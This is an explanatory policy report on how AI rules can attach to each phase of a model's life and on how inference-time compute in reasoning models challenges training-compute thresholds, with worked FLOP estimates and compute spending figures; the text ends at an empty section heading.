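# Where AI rules can attach in a model's life: training, fine-tuning and inference, and the rise of inference-time compute

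## The phases of a model's life and the three things a rule can aim at

The developer of a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trains it, adjusts it, uses it inside the company, releases it, runs it for customers and eventually switches it off. Other people may also change the model after its release. A law can attach a duty to any of these phases. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on a developer whose model took more than a fixed amount of computation to train. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish their safety precautions and report serious incidents. The choice of phase determines who has to act, what an inspector can check, and how much can go wrong before the duty begins.

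No standard list of phases exists. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey of general-purpose models, treated training as one of several stages, followed by adaptation and deployment. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, uses two phases, development and deployment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) sorts legal provisions into four layers (data, model, distribution, application) but leaves out risk management and auditing because those duties apply throughout a model's life. This section divides a model's life more finely, into seven phases. A new phase begins wherever a different person takes over or a different thing comes into existence, because a regulator's options change at those points.

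### One model, from first run to withdrawal

Pretraining comes first and has usually taken up most of the computation used to train a model. The developer gathers a very large body of text and other data, and a training program has the model predict it piece by piece, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each error. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Pretraining runs on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Outsiders can notice a cluster this large, and *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), points out that some of these sites show up in satellite images. Where the developer rents its chips, the cloud company also meters their use for billing.

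Compute is the amount of calculation a task uses. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. FLOPs measure the total number of operations, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, mistakenly define them as operations "per second". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks.

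Post-training covers all the training the original developer does after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers. Other people can also fine-tune the model later, and often do. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. Developers also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning models learn in this phase to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning at usually around 1% of that for pretraining. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of all training compute. The phase produces test results and checkpoints, which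 are saved copies of the weights, but outsiders see very little of either.

The next phase is internal use, when the developer uses the model before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the compute spent on an answer or a task, rather than on training, is inference-time compute. During internal use, copies of the model run on company machines, and outsiders learn of them only if the company discloses them or an employee talks. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the danger in this phase may not lie in any one model. They imagine a firm with a very capable autonomous model that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker one that does. Testing each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

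Release gives people outside the company access to the model, either through a hosted service, where the weights stay on machines the developer controls, or as open weights that anyone can download. The essay *Responsibility follows control* notes that a hosted provider typically sets the terms of access and decides on updates, whereas open weights can spread those powers over several organisations. In both cases, the model becomes visible and outsiders can test it.

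A hosted release begins a long phase of serving users. Each request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and their requests can eventually use more compute in total than training did. One company may develop the model, another rent out the chips and a third build the product. Users also interact with more than the model. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface and the calls to other software. Only the operator can see the service's logs, although anyone can query it.

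A downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who changes the model. Fine-tuning alters the weights, but many other changes don't. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) covers instructions, the documents a model looks things up in, and direct steering of its internal signals, all of which can alter behaviour without changing the weights. For example, a hospital that replaces its model's clinical guidelines every quarter changes the system each time without any training. Someone who modifies a downloaded model on a private machine can do so without anyone else knowing.

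The last phase is withdrawal. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats it as a separate phase and gives its top mark only to national rules that cover data retention and the retirement of systems. The operator of a hosted model can stop the service and delete the weights, but when the publisher of an open-weight model takes down the download page, the copies people have already downloaded remain.

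### Trigger and target

A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force, such as a compute total, a test result, a release or a company's yearly spending. Its target is what the rule aims at. In the AI Act, the trigger is a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model trained above it must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure, but none of these duties limits compute.

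Ball and Ramakrishnan base their proposal on this separation. They prefer a trigger based on the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and duties that cover the company's general conduct, including how it protects its technical secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. They also allow a mixture in which training one model with 10²⁶ FLOP would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law.

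Arguments about compute rules go wrong when they confuse what triggers a rule with what the rule restricts. Critics object that FLOP are a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler agree that the measure is crude, but say it should serve only as a first filter, after which tests of the model decide what precautions it needs. That is a good answer to the objection that compute is the wrong thing to restrict, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model that the filter misses. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a possible example in o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could outperform many of the largest models in coding and mathematics while almost certainly falling below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. They also argue against using dangerous abilities as the trigger, because a developer that takes on duties by discovering such an ability has a reason not to look for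 it.

A rule can aim at a model's creation (whether and how anyone may make it), its behaviour (what it may do or output), or control over it (who may hold, access, change or stop it). These categories are a convenience for sorting rules. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar division, splitting government oversight into hardware, creation and proliferation. Asking what would breach a rule helps to classify it. Training without a permit breaches a creation rule, a forbidden answer breaches a behaviour rule, and unauthorised possession of the weights breaches a control rule.

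One law can contain all three. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for reports on the training of large models, the results of red-teaming (paying people to make a model misbehave), and who possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

### Rules sorted by phase and target

The table gives one rule or proposal for each pairing, though some never took effect. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, which appears twice, is a flow chart in which developers train a small version first, have outsiders evaluate it, and only then scale up. The descriptions of the state laws and the federal steps of June 2026 are based on CSIS and on Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Those of most older American measures are based on *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

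| Phase | Creation | Behaviour | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Responsible Advanced AI Act (2024 proposal): permit before large runs | AI:FAR: checkpoints go to outside evaluators | US Commerce Department (2024 proposal): cloud firms identify foreign customers training large models |
| Post-training | EU AI Act: fine-tuning counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Order 14110 (revoked): report red-team results | EU AI Act: cybersecurity for the model |
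| Internal use | Ball and Ramakrishnan: disclose decisions likely to raise capability sharply | Ball and Ramakrishnan: disclose dangerous tendencies at regular intervals | SB 53: keep unauthorised staff away from the weights |
| Release | New York's RAISE Act: publish the developer's safety protocol | Federal order of June 2026: voluntary government testing | US request to OpenAI in June 2026: hold back GPT-5.6 |
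| Service to users | California AI Transparency Act: build in watermarking | EU AI Act: tell people they are dealing with AI | Export directive of June 2026: no access to two Anthropic models for non-US citizens |
| Changes by others | SB 1047 (vetoed): fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP makes a new covered model | *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy*: record recurring updates to prompts and documents | *The Role of Compute Thresholds*: lower threshold for open-weight models |
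| Withdrawal | AI:FAR: stop development after a failed evaluation | State safety protocols: intervene fast when risk becomes unacceptable | SB 1047 (vetoed): ability to shut the model down fully |

Some entries could fit in another category. Watermarking, for instance, matters once a model's outputs circulate, but only the people who build the system can add it, so a watermarking requirement works as a rule about how systems are built.

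### One harm, several places to stop it

Suppose the harm is a model that helps someone break into a company's network. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal addressed this at the training stage, through checks on foreign customers who rent American computing power to train a model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Acting this early has advantages, since there are few parties to check and the model doesn't exist yet. But a model learns to attack software largely by learning to understand software, and a rule on the training run can't block the first skill while allowing the second. LawAI considers early intervention blunt in general, because nobody yet knows who will use the model or for what.

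After pretraining, the developer can teach the model to refuse harmful requests and hire a red team to test the refusals. This sacrifices far less than forgoing the model, but it also annoys legitimate users, since security testers and attackers ask many of the same questions. The refusals last only while the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. The same policy therefore has to include securing the weights during internal use, though this doesn't stop a paying customer with bad intentions from misusing the model.

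Rules that apply at release govern who gets access to the model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Restricting such a model keeps it from attackers, but also from most of the people who would use it to fix the same flaws. According to the Center for American Progress, a federal executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, and export controls followed on June 12. CSIS describes the result as a directive that blocked non-US citizens from Mythos and a related model, Fable. Citizenship is a poor guide to who intends a cyberattack, but a company can check it the same day.

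The operator of a hosted service can target misuse much more precisely. It can verify customers, watch for patterns of requests that look like an intrusion, and close one account without affecting the others. This requires continuous monitoring of all users and staff who can tell an attack from an authorised test. None of these measures work on an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine. The law can then only target the attacker or whoever modified the model, and LawAI notes that ordinary enforcement needs a defendant whom a court can identify and reach. Foreign or anonymous hackers often don't meet that condition. Withdrawing a model would end a hosted service at once, but downloaded copies would keep running.

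The timing of a rule therefore affects who bears the burden of achieving the same aim. An early rule burdens everyone who wanted the model for something harmless, while the burden of a later rule falls on the operator, who has to monitor use, and on the victims when monitoring fails. For a fast attack on a power grid or a hospital, LawAI's reasoning favours prevention, since a remedy may come too late to matter.

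### Why the early compute rules chose training

Order 14110 introduced the first working compute threshold in October 2023, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the AI Act followed in 2024 with a lower one. Both counted training compute. Large training runs were expensive. Sam Altman of OpenAI said GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million, and researchers put Google's Gemini Ultra between $70 million and $290 million. Few organisations could pay for such a run, so a threshold spared universities and small companies without a list of exemptions. Training runs were also slow and took planning. The AI Act says that developers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The runs also took place in large data centres, where someone was metering the use of the chips.

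The other phases offered little of this. Inference consisted of a very large number of small requests. Fine-tuning took little compute and, as Heim and Koessler observed, many developers would repeat it on the same model, so a new measurement each time was impractical.

All this assumed that a model got most of its ability from pretraining. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view when these thresholds appeared was that pretraining used roughly 99% of a model's training compute. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that did better on many tasks the longer it computed on each question.

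## How reasoning models spend compute in training and in use

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces both. The score rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) in one chart and with the compute o1 used on each problem in the other. The compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain took several times more compute than the one before. Newer models have long since overtaken o1, but developers still improve results in both ways. They do the RL once, before release, whereas every new answer needs its own compute.

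### Making a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts out as an ordinary pretrained model, which has learned to predict tokens (words or parts of words). It can continue almost any text, including the working for a maths problem. It has learned what such working tends to look like, but nothing in pretraining favours working that reaches the right answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to make a model reason at greater length. The developer collects tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions or coding exercises with tests. The model then makes several attempts at one problem, say 16, which differ because the software picks each token partly at random. A checker marks every attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. This process repeats many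 thousands of times with other problems. Because the checker marks only the result, nobody has to specify how to reason. If attempts that double-check a step or abandon a dead end succeed more often, the model learns to do those things more often, and its attempts tend to get longer.

Developers usually combine RL with fine-tuning on example solutions, according to a 2025 article that the AI research institute Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. In the article's clearest case, RL raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME problems over 8,000 rounds of training. This stage took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model.

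Epoch AI also compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, but OpenAI has confirmed neither point. RL can't explain the whole gain, because o1 wrote much longer answers as well as having more training.

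Many useful tasks have no answer that a simple program can check, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to score attempts at them. Building one can mean generating and judging millions of responses. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" of this kind for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. Developers also use models to produce the exercises, as they did for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, by generating practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. All of this takes compute that isn't included in a count of the main model's own training.

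Nobody outside the large companies knows how much of their training compute now goes to RL. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year, and that RL could soon take up most of the total. The tenfold rate can't have lasted long, because RL that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute catches up after one tenfold increase and can then grow only about as fast as the developer's supply of chips. The published figures don't show whether RL overtook pretraining in the models of 2026.

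### Ways to spend compute on an answer

The simplest way for a model to spend more compute in use is to write more. A reasoning model's chain of steps is often far longer than the answer the user sees, and each token in it takes about as much calculation as a token in the answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, describes how the chain lets a model break a task into parts, notice mistakes and change course. Many models have an effort setting. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, for instance, have low, medium and high settings, so whoever runs the model decides how much compute to use. A thousand times the usual amount may be justified for a hard proof, but not for a recipe request. Long chains are slow because the model can't write a token until it has written the previous one.

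An operator can avoid the wait by running the same problem in parallel, say 16 times, and then choosing among the results by taking the most common answer, running tests on each or asking another model to judge. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Real attempts aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The operator also needs a way to identify a correct attempt. A test suite for a program can often do that, but with a 10% success rate a majority vote would usually fail, because a more common wrong answer would beat a right one that appeared only once or twice.

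Search applies the same idea to unfinished attempts. The software extends several partial solutions, scores them, drops the weak ones and puts more compute into the rest. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. Its network estimated which moves were promising in a given position and who would win. A search program called that network thousands of times to explore moves and replies, and the combination played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, which turned the compute used for search into a lasting improvement in the weights.

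An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act, for example by running code, opening files or searching the web. The program sends the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Anthropic's Claude Code works roughly like this. A long programming job can take hundreds of calls, and each call may involve a long chain of reasoning. An agent may also start other agents, which multiplies the total compute used.

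Operators can combine all these methods, and the amount of compute they use can vary widely. Forethought notes that OpenAI demonstrated o3, the successor to o1, using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. How far inference compute can replace training varies by task.

### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb roughly estimate total compute from a model's number of parameters, which here means its number of weights.

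Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies an incoming number by each weight and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per weight for each token. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training needs about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per weight per token.

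Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models the formulas should include only those active parameters. Ruiloba Portilla lists the larger gpt-oss model at 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, so each token takes about 10 billion FLOP. Using all 117 billion would give a result 23 times too high.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 14 trillion training tokens. Pretraining takes

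6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a little below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. In use, each token takes 2 × 100 × 10⁹ = 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 100 million such answers a day take 10²² FLOP. At that rate, serving users takes 840 days to use as much compute as pretraining did. With answers of 20,000 tokens, the daily total is 4 × 10²³ FLOP and the service catches up in 21 days.

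The table adds two heavier uses, also at 100 million a day. The agent in the last row makes 200 calls, and each call adds 2,000 new tokens, some written by the model and some returned by its tools.

| Use | Tokens | FLOP per use | Days to match pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 840 |
| Long chain of reasoning | 20,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 21 |
| 16 long chains in parallel | 320,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 |
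| Agent task | 400,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.05 |

The last two rows show how much compute such work takes, rather than what a company would offer everyone. At a million agent tasks a day, which is easier to imagine, the service would take 105 days to use as much compute as pretraining.

These formulas omit a good deal, some of which matters more for reasoning models than for older ones. To write a new token, a model also compares it with the tokens that came before, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. In a conventional model of about 100 billion parameters, with 80 layers each 10,000 numbers wide, the comparison adds roughly a third to the computation for the 20,000th token. Past about 60,000 tokens, it takes more computation than everything in the formula. Developers have found ways to reduce this, so the true figure depends on the model's design.

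The figures in the agent row also hold only if the operator stores the model's earlier calculations. Otherwise the model would have to reprocess the whole history at every call, and the 200 calls would involve about 40 million tokens instead of 400,000. Two operators running the same agent on the same task could therefore differ a hundredfold in compute.

The formulas also leave out abandoned training runs, reward models, and the compute that other models used to write training data. Their results don't convert neatly into time or money. When a model writes one token at a time, the chip repeatedly fetches weights from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. Better memory and software can therefore produce more tokens from the same theoretical capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while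 compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### Inference before, beside and after release

The worked example includes only the inference used to serve users. A developer also runs inference during RL and when its own staff use the model, even if it has no customers.

Every attempt a model makes at a problem during RL is inference. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6, so if a developer uses every attempt once, inference makes up a quarter of the compute. Developers often discard attempts, for instance when the model solves a problem every time and has nothing left to learn from it. If only one attempt in four is used for training, inference takes 8 FLOP for every 6 of training, or 57% of the total. Its share of chip time is probably even higher, because generating tokens one at a time uses chips inefficiently.

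If the developer of the example model adds an RL stage a fifth the size of pretraining, the ratio for R1-Zero, that stage would use 1.68 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, this is enough for about 105 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, roughly as many long answers as the example service gives in a day. The RL stage would also bring total training compute to just over 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether the model crosses the AI Act's threshold would depend on which parts of that compute count under the Act.

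Internal use covers engineers asking the model to write code, agents running experiments, and models writing training text for other models, including their own successors. This can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating text with GPT-4o for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took the equivalent of about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget, though phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic text. The same compute is inference for the model that writes the text and part of training for the model that learns from it.

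According to Forethought, whether new inference compute goes into training or into serving customers matters more than how fast pretraining will keep growing. Inference compute used during training can produce a better model, which anyone with the weights can then run at the ordinary price. When the compute is used to serve a customer, it improves one answer but does not change the weights.

Developers also consider how much compute inference will use when they choose a model's size. For a fixed training budget, DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter. With 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would mean a model of about 265 billion parameters trained on 5.3 trillion tokens. The example model is much smaller and trains on far more text, at 140 tokens per parameter. It will probably perform somewhat worse, but it needs only 38% as much compute to produce each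 token. The 20,000-token service would use as much compute as pretraining in 21 days with the example model, compared with 8 days with the larger one.

Developers have increasingly made this trade. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size, relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends, has been falling by about half every 15 months. This is consistent with developers planning to run their models heavily, though his data can't show whether they made the models smaller for serving customers or for RL.

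### How developers divide their compute

Most figures are in dollars, and few separate the uses that matter here. According to reports in The Information and The New York Times that Epoch AI relies on, OpenAI's 2024 spending was $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. OpenAI published none of these numbers.

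"Training" in such reports covers much more than the runs that produce released models. Epoch AI concludes, from the same reporting and its own estimates of those runs, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A developer tries many designs at small scale, repeats failed runs and tests methods that never reach a product. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 12% of 2025 research and development compute at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its Hailuo video models (90% confidence interval 6.4% to 23.5%). It describes this ratio as close to OpenAI's. So counting only the final run may capture just an eighth or so of the compute behind a model.

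Final training runs don't always grow. OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's supply of computing power kept growing in the meantime, which left more for other uses.

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to go public. Its accounts give total spending on compute and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses these figures to estimate the rest.

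| Anthropic's spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Estimated |

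On these figures, service to paying customers fell from at most 44% of compute spending to at most 27%, even though revenue rose fourteenfold. Including free users brings the 2026 share to about a third, so even a popular AI company can spend most of its compute on something other than serving users. As the worked example shows, service can quickly overtake one pretraining run, but Anthropic also pays for experiments, RL and its own use of Claude, and these have grown faster than service.

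Inference as a whole takes more than a third of the compute if RL and internal use are large, but Anthropic doesn't separate them from pretraining. The company also says customers want more computing power than it has. It might have served more customers if it had more chips, so the split partly reflects a shortage and a choice about whom to put first.

Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amended filing on November 2. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter at $9.9 billion. Spending was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and, by subtraction, about $3.4 billion in the first. Computation didn't rise as steeply as spending, because about $5 billion of the third-quarter total went on capacity rented at short notice. The company said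 this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). OpenAI is still the larger buyer. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple OpenAI's 2025 compute budget.

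Compute purchases reveal little about how the chips will be used. Anthropic has signed compute and infrastructure contracts worth about $895 billion, most of which run for years, but it manages its capacity as a single pool for all kinds of work. It can move chips between serving customers and training without buying more.

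## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A law with a training-compute threshold assumes that models trained with more compute can do more. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, challenged this assumption in the Forethought paper of February 2025. If a user can buy capability at the moment of use, by paying for longer reasoning or more attempts, the training total stops predicting what a model can do. Ord gave a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

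Effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of added inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The extra inference is equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The main limit he saw was that many methods reach a plateau where no amount of extra inference helps, though he thought developers were quickly pushing that point back.

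### What follows if users buy capability

Ord considers a case where pretraining stalls or nearly stalls and most new compute goes into serving users. He treats inference used during training as a separate case with different consequences.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the chips used to train a large model can later run millions of copies of it. If good performance takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once, so a new model has less effect on the world in its first weeks. The first system able to do a person's job might also cost more than the person. Ord sees some benefit in that, because researchers could study the system and governments could watch it work before it changed the economy.

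This interval may be short. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. At Epoch AI's estimated rates, a system that initially costs ten times a worker's wage would cost the same as the worker after 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models distilled from larger ones, which would make costs appear to fall faster than they do.

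Expensive inference also makes stolen weights less valuable, because a thief saves the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. Open-weight models are likewise less useful to people who download them if good results require a large cluster, so Ord expects both the benefits and the dangers of open release to shrink.

Costly answers also change the business of AI. Selling AI has resembled selling software, with high development costs and a low cost for each extra customer, which favours a few large companies. A higher cost per answer weakens that advantage and may leave room for smaller firms. It also means that richer customers get better results, and Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to its most inference-heavy version. Anthropic's accounts don't fit this scenario well, however, since the share of its compute spending that went on paying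 customers fell between 2025 and 2026.

A training run works best in one place, while operators can spread inference over many sites. If inference compute replaced some training compute, developers would have less need for giant data centres with their own power plants, and governments that watch the largest sites would learn less about who has a frontier model.

### The more cautious version of October 2025

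Eight months later, GovAI, a research centre, published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which softened several claims. In the February abstract, Ord had predicted that inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". In the October version, Ord wrote that it would "potentially undermine" rules that rely on those thresholds, and that the value of securing weights and the importance of open-weight models would fall only "somewhat".

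Some of the changes are substantive. Ord now says that thresholds need not be abandoned, because models with a lot of training can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable. He also adds an exception to the argument about stolen weights. A thief who wants to serve millions of customers faces a huge bill, but someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as building a chemical or biological weapon, does not. Inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for that person's tasks.

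A rough calculation shows how much this exception matters. The 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section uses 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 20,000-token answer. An answer that used ten thousand times as much would take 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one A100 chip could theoretically perform in a day and a half. The model wouldn't fit on a single A100 and would run well below full speed, but a small group could still afford a handful of such answers. How much they would gain depends on where the plateau lies.

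### Exchange rates before reasoning models

Ord based his rule partly on Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, who compared several ways of spending more compute on use and less on training. They had no reasoning models to test. Their evidence came from programs that play the board game Hex, from image models, and from language models that attempt coding and mathematics problems many times. They expected the exchange rate to vary by task:

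| Kind of task | Extra inference per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with steps or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The figures in the last row depend on the checker. More attempts kept helping AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, as long as it could submit all of them. When it could submit only ten, cutting training compute tenfold took about 28 times the inference compute. Beyond that point, further attempts stopped helping because the system couldn't pick out the right ones. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the largest figures, which came from extending a curve over twice the range of their data. A similar curve for mathematics had levelled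 off. They expected few economically important tasks to be this easy to check, but named hacking and chip design as possible examples.

A later theoretical paper, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), reached a compatible result. In its simplified mathematical model, drawing more candidate answers helps more than adding training data when the task is easy enough and the program scoring the answers is good. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

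### Benchmark scores at different token budgets

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on reasoning models in August 2026, during a fellowship at MIRI, which has proposed an international agreement built on training-compute limits. He combined public test results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. His main comparisons use GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam (a broad test of expert knowledge), and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens a model wrote and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then did the same for models grouped by training compute.

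In every release period examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then flattened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Newer models also scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The gain from each increase in tokens showed no steady trend.

His exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models in one group needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. The post calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a ratio of 25, but the actual ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders. The error makes inference look like a worse substitute for training than it is in these data, though both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks.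 Ord's factor of 0.7 happens to imply 1.4 orders, and the corrected ratio would make it about 0.86.

The corrected ratio still counts tokens, and a larger model uses more compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters, so generating 14 times as many tokens with the smaller model would take only 4.5 times the inference compute. Real models depart from that rule, and most closed developers don't publish their training compute, so the true compute ratio could be quite different.

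His figures may also understate how well inference can replace training because the models differ in age. Models with more training compute tend to be newer and to have better data and methods, so the analysis may credit training compute with gains that came from those improvements. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* illustrates how much methods matter with the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Such efficiency weakens the link between training compute and capability even if inference compute doesn't increase. His analysis also covers mostly science and other checkable tasks, and it leaves out repeated attempts at the same problem.

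Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two OpenAI models avoids much of the problem with age. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. It uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, so token counts are a fairly good measure of inference compute here. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but how much each model gained from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more.

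These slopes rest on only two effort settings per model. Still, the larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, which suggests that on hard problems a small model can't make up for limited training just by writing more. The post's policy section concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks, but the post's own results don't support that.

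### Training that makes inference useful

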